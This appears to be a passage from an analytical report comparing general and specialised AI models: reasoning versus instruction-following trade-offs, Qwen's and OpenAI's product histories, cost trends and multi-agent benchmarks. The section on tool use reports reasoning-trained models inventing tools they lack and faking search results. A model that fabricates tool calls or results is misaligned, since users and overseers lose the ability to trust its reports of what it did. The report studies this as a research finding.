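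Most of this experiment varied only the prompt, so it shows that using the reasoning mode can lower scores but provides little evidence about the effects of training. When the team trained a small classifier to choose when reasoning would help, Llama3-8B's score recovered to 69.7%. The paper also compared models trained to reason with their ordinary counterparts and found much smaller losses. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% on IFEval without extended thinking and 90.2% with it, while DeepSeek's V3 scored 85.2% and its reasoning model R1 83.3%.

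Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested the effect of training more directly. They took 420 problems from existing mathematics tests, added conditions such as answering in Chinese or avoiding commas, and trained several small models on mathematics in different ways. Some models copied about 18,000 worked solutions from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Others learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The results for Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with 7 billion weights, were:

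| Training | Problems with every condition met (%) | Average on mathematics tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 15.95 | 13.59 |
| Copying worked solutions | 7.86 | 23.10 |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning, with a small reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.52 | 24.80 |

Every method made the model better at mathematics but worse at meeting the conditions. Nothing in the training rewarded meeting them, so the decline looks more like forgetting than a conflict between two objectives. The model was also a base model that already met all the conditions in only one problem out of six, so its score could not fall far.

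Another experiment by Fu and colleagues is harder to explain as forgetting. They gave a model with 1.5 billion weights more reinforcement learning on the same problems, and varied only the maximum length of its responses. With a limit of about 1,000 tokens, its score for meeting the conditions in a request rose from 17.1% to 19.1%, while its mathematics score fell from 36.1% to 28.7%. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, its score for meeting conditions fell to 14.3% and its mathematics score rose to 39.8%. Longer reasoning puts more text between the request and the answer, which may make the model more likely to lose track of the request. Repeating the conditions at the end of the reasoning raised the larger Qwen3-32B's score for meeting them from 43.8% to 59.3%, but its share of correct answers fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

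Adding a stage at the start of training can improve a model at both mathematics and following instructions. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) compares ordinary reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B with training that begins with a stage in which the model does not write out its thinking. Both used the same amount of computation. The model with the extra stage scored 80.8% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and 71.3% on IFEval, a test of following instructions. The model without it scored 78.8% and 65.1%. At least part of the trade-off between the two skills therefore comes from the training method.

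### Copying solutions and learning by trial

The choice between training on examples and reinforcement learning matters even more for general ability. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 open reasoning models and found that many were good at mathematics but had improved little elsewhere or had become worse. Models trained by reinforcement learning had mostly kept or improved their other skills, while those trained on examples had often lost some.

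These models differed in many other ways, so the team ran a controlled experiment. They trained two copies of one base model, Qwen3-14B, on the same set of mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy learned to reproduce worked solutions by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other made its own attempts and received a reward for correct answers. The researchers then tested both on mathematics, on other reasoning (science, programming, medicine and planning) and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as answering questions in a conversation and following instructions.

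| Average score (%) | Base model | Copying worked solutions | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks with little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.

Both methods taught the model mathematics well. Copying cut its average score on the simpler tasks by more than half, while reinforcement learning raised it. The score on IFEval fell from 69.2% to 42.3% with copying and rose slightly, to 70.0%, with reinforcement learning. On the planning test, which uses the sort of problems an agent faces, both methods raised the score from 10.7% to more than 65%.

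This comparison comes close to testing the transfer argument for one general model, because it isolates the effect of reasoning training on other skills. The result supports that argument if the developer uses reinforcement learning. The evidence is weaker for conversation, since none of the tests measured whether people liked the replies. Some of the changes may also reflect the form of the answers more than the model's ability. After copying, the model scored 2.3% on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise invented facts. Guessing yes or no would score far higher, so the model probably failed to answer in the expected form.

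Reinforcement learning mostly adjusts the probabilities of responses the model could already produce, whereas copying another model also passes on that model's habits, including ones unrelated to getting the answer right. Huan and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly changed the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while copying changed many unrelated words too. They also found that, for tasks with little reasoning, the model's internal activity shifted by almost the same amount on average with both methods (38.2 for copying and 36.9 for reinforcement learning), so this measure doesn't explain why only copying lowered the scores.

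Reinforcement learning doesn't always protect other skills. In the experiments by Fu and colleagues, it made the 7-billion-weight model worse at meeting conditions attached to mathematics problems, though less so than copying did. The models and tests in the two studies differ too much to show which result is more typical. Both studies suggest that building a reasoning model cheaply, by copying another model's solutions, is likely to produce a more specialised model than reinforcement learning would. Some of the apparent division between types may therefore come from how developers trained the models rather than from the jobs. DeepSeek's method of merging specialists, in which the student learns from its own responses, avoids part of the problem with copying.

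### Reasoning and tool use

Reasoning seems to help a model use tools, but it can also make the model call tools that don't exist. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) took 296 tools, wrote requests that a model could answer only with a particular one, and then withheld it. The model had either no tools or only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was to admit that it couldn't help. If a model that fails this test is asked for today's fares to Lisbon and has no web access, it might pretend to run a search and report made-up prices.

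Researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tool-use tasks by reinforcement learning. One called tools directly, and the other wrote out its thinking before each call. The data, rewards and settings were otherwise the same.

| Training | Invents a tool when it has none (%) | Invents or misuses a tool when it has an irrelevant one (%) | Reward on tool-use tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
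| Direct tool calls | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| Thinking before tool calls | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Thinking made the model much better at tasks it could do, but much worse at recognising when it couldn't do a task. The model that had learned to think also improved outside its training tasks, rising from 13.6% to 23.5% on a separate test of tool use over several turns. Its ability to follow instructions hardly changed. Even reinforcement learning on school mathematics, which involved no tools, led the original model to make up more tools.

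Yin and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to reasoning, but the comparison allows another explanation. The version that thought first also learned more from the training, as its reward shows, and the training taught it to use tools. A model that learns to use tools well, but sees too few examples of when to refuse, may try to use them everywhere. The mathematics experiment suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

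Training the model to prefer honest refusals when a tool was missing, while still using tools that were available, cut the rate at which it invented tools from 90.2% to 55.8%. But its reward on ordinary tool-use tasks also fell, from 0.45 to 0.34. Telling it in the prompt not to use tools it hadn't been given reduced the rate only to 87.5%. These results show a trade-off between acting and refusing. A separate tool-using model would face the same trade-off, and would still need some reasoning ability to judge whether a task was possible.

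Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, looked for interference between reasoning and tool use inside a model's weights. They trained models to answer factual questions with a search engine. They trained one version only on the tokens in which the model reasoned, another only on those in which it called the search tool, and a third on both. Each version answered each question 50 times.

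To measure the interaction, the team converted each success rate *s* to log-odds, *z* = ln(*s* ÷ (1 − *s*)). With the terms rearranged, their measure for a single question is

interaction = *z*_both − *z*_tool − *z*_reasoning + *z*_base

If the base model answers a question correctly 20% of the time, the tool-trained version 50% and the reasoning-trained version 40%, a version trained in both should get about 73% when the two gains are added in log-odds. If it gets only 60%, the interaction is about −0.58, which the team counts as interference. Yet 60% is better than the result of either kind of training alone. A negative interaction means that the gains add up to less than expected, not necessarily that one skill has damaged the other.

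Reasoning and tool use interacted negatively on most questions. The interference was concentrated on questions that a model could solve with either skill alone, where the second skill had little to add. The two skills were more likely to interact positively on questions that needed both.

Li and colleagues also measured the angle between the gradients for reasoning and for tool calls, and found that it was nearly a right angle. They conclude that training on both pushes the weights in a compromise direction that suits neither. This is a milder problem than the opposing pull in the example with two weights, because when the gradients are at right angles, a small step for one skill doesn't harm the other. Progress is slower only if the two skills must share a step of limited size, in which case each makes about 71% of the progress it would make alone.

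The researchers got better evidence by separating the two kinds of update. They froze the base model and used LoRA to train two small add-ons, one on the reasoning tokens and the other on the tool calls. The system switched between them as it wrote. On seven question-answering tests, a model with 3 billion weights averaged 39.9% with separate add-ons, compared with 33.6% when it learned both skills in the same weights. A single add-on of the same total size did no better than the shared training, so the gain came from separation and not from extra capacity. When the researchers gave both systems identical search results, the separated one still answered better.

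The experiment shows that learning the two skills together hurts performance, at least in small models. But it is weak support for separate products, because the system with two add-ons shared a base and an interface and still performed nearly as well as one with two complete models. Developers can therefore get most of the benefit of division inside one model. The main drawback of the add-on system is that switching add-ons in mid-answer makes it harder to serve many users at once.

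### Alibaba's split and reunion of Qwen3

In April 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3, a family of models that could either think at length or answer directly. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) follows one of them, with 32 billion weights, through the later stages of its training. Adding the direct mode made this model slightly worse at programming but better at several general skills. Its programming score in thinking mode was 68.4 after reinforcement learning on reasoning, 67.2 after the team added the direct mode, and 65.7 after general reinforcement learning. The stage that added the direct mode improved the model by 10.9 points on questions with false premises and by 8.0 points on keeping to a requested length.

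Three months later, Alibaba's team gave up the combined design. The team said it had consulted the community and would train the two kinds of model separately "so we can get the best quality possible", according to a statement quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025). Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, reports that the team released the "Instruct" model, which answers directly, on 21 July, a programming model on 22 July and the "Thinking" model on 25 July. This is the clearest case of a large developer dividing a model by job after trying to combine the jobs.

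*From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*, an essay by a former leader of the Qwen team, attributes the conflict between direct and thinking modes more to the training data than to the network. A good direct model is brief, follows formats exactly and responds quickly, while a good thinking model uses more tokens on hard problems and explores alternatives. The author writes that these two profiles "pull against each other", and that carelessly mixing their training data makes the thinking bloated and indecisive and the direct answers less reliable and more expensive. Many business customers also wanted a cheap model for repetitive work such as labelling and extracting data, and had no use for the thinking mode. The newsletter Interconnects similarly judged at the time that the convenience of a hybrid did not justify the difficulty of training it.

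The separate models scored better than the April version, but they also had more training and could read texts of up to 262,144 tokens, compared with 32,768 for the earlier model without special adjustments. Alibaba did not release a combined model with the same improvements, so it is unclear how much the separation itself helped.

The division lasted about seven months. Qwen3.5 put thinking and direct answers back into one set of weights, according to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm. Unsloth's *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B-MTP-GGUF* dates that series to February 2026. The large Qwen3.5 model thinks by default, but one of the smallest, with 2 billion weights, answers directly unless a developer turns thinking on, according to Qwen. Qwen3.6 kept the combined design, with thinking on by default and a setting to turn it off, according to FriendliAI's *Qwen3.6 Highlights*.

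The Qwen models kept improving after Alibaba returned to a single model. On a test of professional tasks carried out by agents, Qwen3.5 had a rating of 1,221, against 860 for the earlier 235-billion-weight Qwen3, although Qwen3.5 was also larger and had a new architecture. Alibaba's experience fits the view that the conflict depends on data and methods. The conflict was serious enough in mid-2025 that a capable team separated the models, but by early 2026 the company could manage it well enough to combine them again.

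### Small models, large models and better methods

Most of the controlled experiments used open models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights, because researchers outside the leading companies can train and inspect them. A small network has less room to store two skills separately, so results from small models may overstate how much the skills conflict. Even in 2026, the largest model Li and colleagues tested had 14 billion weights.

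But size alone doesn't remove the trade-offs. In *When Thinking Fails*, step-by-step prompting reduced the IFEval score of Llama-3.1-70B by 8.3 points and that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 7.0, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 0.4. The two Claude models were only months apart, and a major difference was that Anthropic had trained the later one to reason. Practice at reasoning may have taught it to keep track of the request while it thought. If so, more reasoning training reduced the conflict between reasoning and following instructions, the opposite of what we would expect if the two skills simply competed.

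The results on invented tools also depend on the generation of the model. When the tool it needed was missing, Qwen3-32B invented one in 5.1% of cases without thinking and 8.8% with thinking. The older Qwen2.5-7B did so in 34.8% of cases in its original version and 74.3% in a version distilled from R1. When an irrelevant tool was available, Qwen3-32B still failed about half the time, with or without thinking.

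The trade-off between warmth and accuracy has the most evidence of persisting at scale, since it appeared in GPT-4o as well as in the smaller models. Using separate models would also help least with this trade-off, because the same reply has to be both kind and correct.

A more basic limitation than model size is that most of the experiments train a network for one job and then test it on another. A developer who wants a general model trains it for all of its jobs and adjusts the mix of training data whenever a score falls. Huan and colleagues trained models only on mathematics, and Ibrahim and colleagues only on warm replies. Their results are therefore better evidence about specialisation that neglects other skills than about the best general model a large company could build. A fairer test would compare one jointly trained model with a set of specialists, using the same total computing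 power for each and working at the scale of current leading models. People would judge the conversations, and programs would check the answers.

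## What companies' products show about cost, speed and separation

A company that sells AI models has to decide how many to train, keep running and offer. Its choices are evidence from a larger scale than most experiments reach, but they are hard to interpret. The number of product names can be larger or smaller than the number of networks behind them, and a company may split its products for pricing reasons that have nothing to do with training. OpenAI is the most useful case because it changed its lineup several times in 16 months and dated each change.

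### The GPT-5 router

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, o3 and three other models in ChatGPT with GPT-5, which it called a unified system. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router to choose between them. The router chose according to the type of conversation, its difficulty, the need for tools and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When users reached their usage limits, a smaller version of each model took over, so GPT-5 included at least four models. OpenAI planned to combine these abilities in a single model "in the near future".

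OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists the fast model as the successor to GPT-4o and the reasoning model as the successor to o3. OpenAI had therefore kept the division between conversational and reasoning models and changed only the menu users chose from. It did not disclose whether the two models shared a base model, so they may have differed only in post-training. GPT-5 Pro was a higher-priced mode of the reasoning model that used extra parallel computation, rather than a separate model.

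OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and how often answers were correct. As with all training on human approval, the first two signals can reward answers that only seem right. If users prefer a quick, plausible answer to a slow, correct one, the router learns to use the fast model. The third signal can offset this only where OpenAI can measure correctness.

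OpenAI partly retreated within days. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the old menu a "very confusing mess" (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*), but after complaints the company brought back GPT-4o for paying users and repaired faulty routing. The Decoder reported that it also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking".

Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who has studied routing, told Goldman that perfecting a router can be as hard as building a recommendation system like Amazon's. Robert Nishihara, a cofounder of the software company Anyscale, still thought routing would last, because developers can upgrade one model in the system without retraining the rest. Aiden Chaoyang He, a cofounder of TensorOpera, expected companies to "spiral" between connecting specialised models and consolidating them,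 depending on engineering costs, computing power and business pressure. What OpenAI did over the next year fit his forecast fairly well.

On 11 December 2025 OpenAI removed its automatic model router for people on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. These users now got GPT-5.2 Instant by default and could select the reasoning model from a menu. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* say the change was meant to maximise choice. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a different explanation from WIRED, where a source familiar with the decision said the router had reduced the number of daily users because reasoning models could take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. Plus and Pro subscribers, who paid more, kept the router.

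The claim about daily users comes from a single anonymous source, but OpenAI's later behaviour fits it. In January 2026 the company shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, saying it had observed that users preferred faster responses.

Cost was probably a reason too. Soon after the launch, Altman said the router had raised the use of reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3* lists the same price for GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking, $14 per million output tokens, so reasoning cost more because it used more tokens. At that price, a 300-token reply costs 0.42 cents. The same reply after 4,700 tokens of reasoning costs 7 cents, nearly 17 times as much. If the share of requests that used reasoning rose from 1% to 7%, the average cost of a request would rise from about 0.49 cents to 0.88 cents,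 or roughly 80%. These are the prices developers pay, not OpenAI's own costs, but the proportions should be similar.

OpenAI kept both models when it removed the router, so the removal is evidence against automatic routing for casual users, or at least against that router, but not against separate types. The fast model was still ChatGPT's most used in March 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced improvements to its tone, relevance and conversational flow, which the company said benchmarks don't always capture.

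### From Instant and Thinking to Chat and Work

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI combined reasoning, coding and tool use in GPT-5.4, while continuing the Instant models separately. It also announced that it would retire the older models GPT-4.5, admired for its prose, and o3, a reasoning model, from ChatGPT because few people used them. In February, OpenAI had removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT, having presented it in May 2025 as "a specialized model that excels at coding tasks".

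In July OpenAI released three GPT-5.6 models and a new desktop app divided into Chat, ChatGPT Work and the programming tool Codex, according to Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026). ChatGPT Work is an agent that uses connected apps and files to produce documents, spreadsheets and websites. In notes for business customers, OpenAI recommended Chat for quick questions and Work for completing tasks from start to finish.

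On 6 August 2026, OpenAI fulfilled much of its promise, made nearly a year earlier, to offer a single model. OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced that one model, GPT-5.6 Sol, would give Plus and Pro users both instant replies and deeper reasoning, which had previously come from two models. A slider would let them set how much it thinks. The company wanted more thinking to feel like the same model taking extra time, without a change of tone. Free users would get a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with a button for harder questions.

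According to the same announcement, OpenAI tuned a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday conversation and offered it only in Chat, while Work and Codex kept the existing version. The Chat version gave more direct answers with less formatting, adapted the detail to the question, and corrected users when agreement wouldn't help them. The announcement describes some of its training, including how it was trained to treat users under 18. The two versions therefore probably shared a base model and differed in post-training, like the Think and Instruct versions of Olmo 3.

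Someone who asks in Chat whether £900 will cover four days in Lisbon wants a sentence or two. In Work, the same person may want a spreadsheet of fares with a link for each. Training a model to be brief suits the first request but could make responses to the second worse. Instructions could partly resolve this conflict between behaviours without changing the model's weights, but OpenAI evidently thought separate tuning was worthwhile.

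The published results don't show what the tuning achieved. In OpenAI's own test on financial, medical and legal questions, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant, and 62% less common with Luna. GPT-5.5 Instant is an older model, so most of the improvement may come from the newer generation rather than the tuning. Comparing the Chat and Work versions on the same conversations and the same tasks would show whether the tuning made either one worse at conversations or tasks, but OpenAI's announcement doesn't include that comparison.

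OpenAI brought its next generation of models, GPT-6, to its work products before Chat. 9to5Mac quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at the time, had "targeted training for professional environments". GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna came to Work and Codex on 22 September 2026, and OpenAI described them as separate from the models in Chat. GPT-6 came to Chat on 7 October. Two more models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6.1 Terra, went only to Work and Codex that autumn. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol followed on 17 November in Work, Codex and the API, which lets developers call the models from their own software. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) notes that people who use only Chat would not see them.

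At the beginning of December 2026, Chat therefore runs GPT-6. Paying users get GPT-6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. According to the October release notes, free and Go users get GPT-6 Luna, and the most intensive setting, called Pro, uses GPT-6 Astra. A Plus subscriber using Chat gets an older model than one who selects GPT-6.2 in Work, which is in the same app.

| Date | Quick replies and long reasoning in ChatGPT | Conversation and work with tools |
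|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Two models joined by a router | One GPT-5 system, with a Codex variant from September |
| December 2025 | Two models; free and Go users choose by hand | Separate Codex models |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.4 combines reasoning, coding and tool use |
| August 2026 | One model with adjustable thinking | Two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Sol at every setting below Pro, for paying users | GPT-6 in Chat, GPT-6.2 available in Work and Codex |

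Timing may explain part of the present gap. GPT-6 Sol reached Chat 15 days after it reached Work, and by 1 December GPT-6.2 had been out for only 14 days. But GPT-6.1 was not released in Chat, which suggests that OpenAI no longer sees every improvement in coding or computer use as relevant to conversation. It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Sol has the same weights in Chat and Work. The shared name isn't proof that it does, because in August two different versions of GPT-5.6 Sol had the same name.

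OpenAI also has a commercial reason for the division. Since August, free users have had unlimited text chats, subject to safeguards against abuse, while tasks in Work and Codex draw on a limited allowance or purchased credits. An agent that runs for an hour can use far more computation than a conversation, and offering it separately makes it easier to charge for. This reason would remain even if one set of weights did both jobs perfectly.

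The router has also nearly disappeared from some paid plans. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models and limits* states that the Instant setting no longer switches to a higher level of thinking automatically, except in workspaces set up for specialised medical routing. Some older models still redirect conversations for safety or personal finance. Users now make the choice that GPT-5 was meant to make for them, with a slider that is simpler than a list of model names.

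OpenAI keeps other specialised models. GPT-Live handles spoken conversation, where delays of a fraction of a second matter. GPT-Rosalind is for life-sciences research, and OpenAI gives access only to approved users. It is specialised by subject, and may well reason, use tools and converse within that subject. OpenAI may keep it separate in order to restrict access, a reason that has little to do with cost or with interference between skills.

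### How other companies divide their models

OpenAI has split conversation from tool use more visibly than any other leading laboratory. Anthropic and Google each offer models that differ mainly in size and price, and people use the same Claude models for both conversation and programming with tools. DeepSeek merged its specialist V4 models into one general model before release.

| Company | What buyers choose between | Deepest known separation between talking, reasoning and acting |
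|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chat, Work or Codex; model; level of thinking | Different post-training (the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic | Model size; level of effort | Modes of one model |
| Google | Model size; level of thinking | Modes of one model |
| DeepSeek | Two model sizes; three levels of thinking | Modes of one model, merged from separately trained specialists |

The table leaves out separate models for live speech and covers only what the companies disclose, so any of them could adjust the weights behind its chat application without the change appearing here. Still, three of the four sell one model for all three jobs, and in August 2026 the fourth combined two of the jobs, quick replies and reasoning, in one model for its paying users. Alibaba has also returned to a combined Qwen model.

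The companies agree much more on dividing their models by capability and price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for "your hardest projects" and Sol for "everyday work". Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, four times Sol's prices of $2 and $10 (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). Both models reason and use tools, so the difference in price doesn't separate reasoning models from tool-using ones. Sol also nearly matches Astra on one measure in a coding test from the software company Cognition.

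### What developers use, and what some of them build

*State of AI*, a study by Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (January 2026), is the largest public source on what developers use, rather than what companies offer. It covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through OpenRouter, a service that lets software reach hundreds of models from different companies through one connection. Reasoning models' share of the tokens rose from almost nothing at the beginning of 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. The share from requests that ended in a tool call also rose.

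The traffic comes from developers and users of their software who chose to go through OpenRouter. It leaves out conversations in the ChatGPT app and usage that businesses buy directly from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Programming grew from about a tenth of the tokens to around half during the year, so the study is most informative about people who write software and those willing to compare models before choosing one.

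Counting tokens also exaggerates the popularity of reasoning. If a request to a reasoning model uses ten times as many tokens as one to an ordinary model, reasoning models need only 10% of the requests to account for 53% of the tokens. The contrast with ChatGPT is still large, since Altman's figure for free users was 7%, even with a router choosing for them. Developers whose software can wait for an answer seem much more willing to use reasoning than people in the middle of a conversation. A single model with a thinking setting can meet both kinds of demand.

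Some developers have gone further and trained their own models. Cursor, which makes a code editor, released Composer in October 2025. The company trained it by reinforcement learning on software projects, using the same kinds of tools it would have in the editor to search code, edit files and run commands. Cursor promoted Composer mainly for its speed, saying it generated text about four times as fast as models of similar ability. That speed matters to a programmer waiting to approve each change.

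Composer is a better example of specialisation than ChatGPT Work, because Cursor sells it only for programming and had no general chatbot to protect. Cursor built the second version, released in March 2026, by adding its own post-training to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The specialised model therefore depends on a general one that another company paid to develop. Composer 2 also reasons, uses tools and explains its changes to the programmer, so it specialises in a subject but combines conversation, tool use and reasoning.

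Cursor has reasons to do this that most companies lack. It receives a very large number of similar requests, and it can observe in its editor whether programmers keep a change. It also competes with its suppliers, since OpenAI and Anthropic sell coding agents. OpenAI had a general model to improve and made the opposite choice in February 2026, when it combined the training of its Codex and GPT-5 lines. A narrow model can make sense for a company with one product, while a company with many products gains from putting a better coding model's abilities into all of them.

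### Whether falling costs remove the case for specialists

Small specialist models are faster and cheaper to use, but developers can now shorten delays in other ways. OpenAI's Ultrafast service provides quicker responses from the same named models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol. OpenAI says that using the service with those two models on the $500-a-month Pro plan consumes the included allowance at six times the standard rate. Customers can therefore buy speed without changing to a different type of model, though few would pay that much for help planning a holiday.

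A cheaper way to shorten the wait is to let the user start reading sooner. GPT-6 in Chat can begin an answer while it is still thinking or using tools, then add what it finds. Thinking Machines uses a second model in the background for much the same purpose. This weakens the argument that written conversation needs a separate model to avoid delay. The argument still has some force for spoken conversation, where timing is tighter.

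Prices are changing quickly too. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If a specialist is *r* times cheaper than a general model today and its own cost stays fixed, general models catch up after

*t* = ln *r* ÷ ln 13 years

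Belcak and colleagues estimated that small models have an advantage of 10 to 30 times. A 10-times advantage would disappear in about 11 months, and a 30-times advantage in about 16. If a company trains a specialist model and doesn't update it, the saving will be fairly short-lived.

But specialists can get cheaper too. If both costs fall 13-fold, a specialist that was 10 times cheaper still is, though it saves less money per task. Suppose a task costs 10 cents with a general model and 1 cent with a specialist that costs $45,000 to build and maintain. The specialist saves 9 cents per task, so it recovers the $45,000 after 500,000 tasks. If both task costs fall 13-fold within a year, to about 0.77 and 0.08 cents, a specialist built then needs 6.5 million tasks to recover the same amount.

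Falling costs therefore raise the volume of work at which a specialist makes sense. Cursor may be well above that volume, while a travel agency planning a few thousand trips is far below it and would do better to rent a general model. The volume needed rises less if building specialists also gets cheaper, as it has with methods such as LoRA.

Epoch AI's estimate is also an average for fixed scores, but as one level of performance becomes cheap, customers move to harder tasks and longer runs, so their bills can be as large as before. A business that sorts a million emails a day has a fixed task and benefits from the whole fall in price. One that wants the best available coding agent pays whatever the newest model costs, and a specialist model can keep its advantage with that buyer for as long as its maker keeps retraining it.

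Much of the fall in prices comes from small models that are still general. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as close to Astra in coding, computer use and professional work, at a fifth of Astra's price per token. In 2025, a buyer who wanted a cheap model for one narrow job had reason to train one. By late 2026, the same buyer could often get a cheap general model that did that job and most others, and would need to train a specialist only if the general model made too many mistakes or took too long.

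## Whether teams of different models outperform one strong model

Even if one general model is cheap and competent at every job, separate types are worth keeping if a team of them does better work. Some teams already beat the best single model in their tests. Sakana AI's Conductor, for example, led GPT-5 by an average of 2.5 points. Such a lead can come from the models' different abilities or different errors, but it can also come from extra computation, which is not by itself a reason to build different types.

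### Where a team's advantage comes from

If three models answer a question and a fourth combines their answers, the system uses roughly four times as much computation as one model answering once. But a single model can also use more computation, by thinking for longer or by answering several times and taking the most common answer. So if a team does better because it uses more computation, that is a reason to use more computation on each question, whichever model answers it.

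Different abilities are a better reason to use a team. A reasoning model might find a combination of flights and rooms for the Lisbon trip that costs less than £900, and a tool-using model might check that they are still available. If neither can do the other's part, giving more computation to one of them won't enable it to do the whole task alone.

Models can also be equally accurate but get different questions wrong. Suppose three models each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right and the majority answer wins. If their errors are independent, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the vote is right 78.4% of the time. If they always fail on the same questions, the vote is right only 70% of the time. Voting on three answers from one model can also improve accuracy, because some of its mistakes vary by chance. Using different models therefore helps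 more only if their errors overlap less than the errors in one model's repeated answers.

A fair test gives the single model the same total computation as the team. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, splits a team's apparent gain into two parts:

team − one answer = (team − best single-model result on the same budget) + (best single-model result on the same budget − one answer)

Teamwork accounts only for the difference between a debate's score and the score of a majority vote on the agents' opening answers, given before any of them has read the others'. In a set of experiments that the paper reanalyses, covering 14 combinations of model and test, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time on average, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote 74.7%. The debate scored 4.5 points higher than a single answer but 3.2 points lower than the vote, so the discussion lowered the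 score while using more computation.

Equal computation can mean equal tokens, cost, time or number of calls. When the models differ in size, the same number of tokens can differ greatly in cost, so price is usually a better measure. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiment, a three-round debate among five copies of a model took 15 calls but used as many tokens as about 22 independent answers, because the agents had to read one another's messages. The budgets don't have to match exactly. If a single model with a smaller budget does as well as a team, the team has no advantage. If the team does better, that shows an advantage only when the single model's budget was at least as large.

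### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared single models with five kinds of team, giving each the same number of thinking tokens. The questions required linking several facts, and every team consisted of copies of one model. Across Qwen3, a model distilled from R1, and two Gemini 2.5 models, the single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget except the smallest. With 500 thinking tokens, it averaged 39.0%, compared with 38.0% for a debate and 37.6% for a team working in sequence. With 100 tokens, the debate scored 37.0% and the single model 29.0%, but 100 tokens were too few for any system to reason usefully.

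Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model can read, and *M* the message one agent makes from *C* and passes to another. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much information one thing gives about another. A message can lose information about the answer but can't contain more than the text it came from. An ideal reader would therefore never do better with the message than with the full text. Real models overlook details in long or noisy texts, so a well-chosen summary may help them. The theorem also doesn't rule out a gain from a second model that interprets the same text better because its training was different.

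A larger experiment, by a team from Google and MIT, used tasks that agents perform through tools. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task and team design, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, including one in which an orchestrator directs several workers:

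| Task | Single agent (%) | Orchestrator and workers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9 | 62.1 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8 | 31.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2 | 50.6 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4 | 27.8 |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 56.8 | 28.2 |

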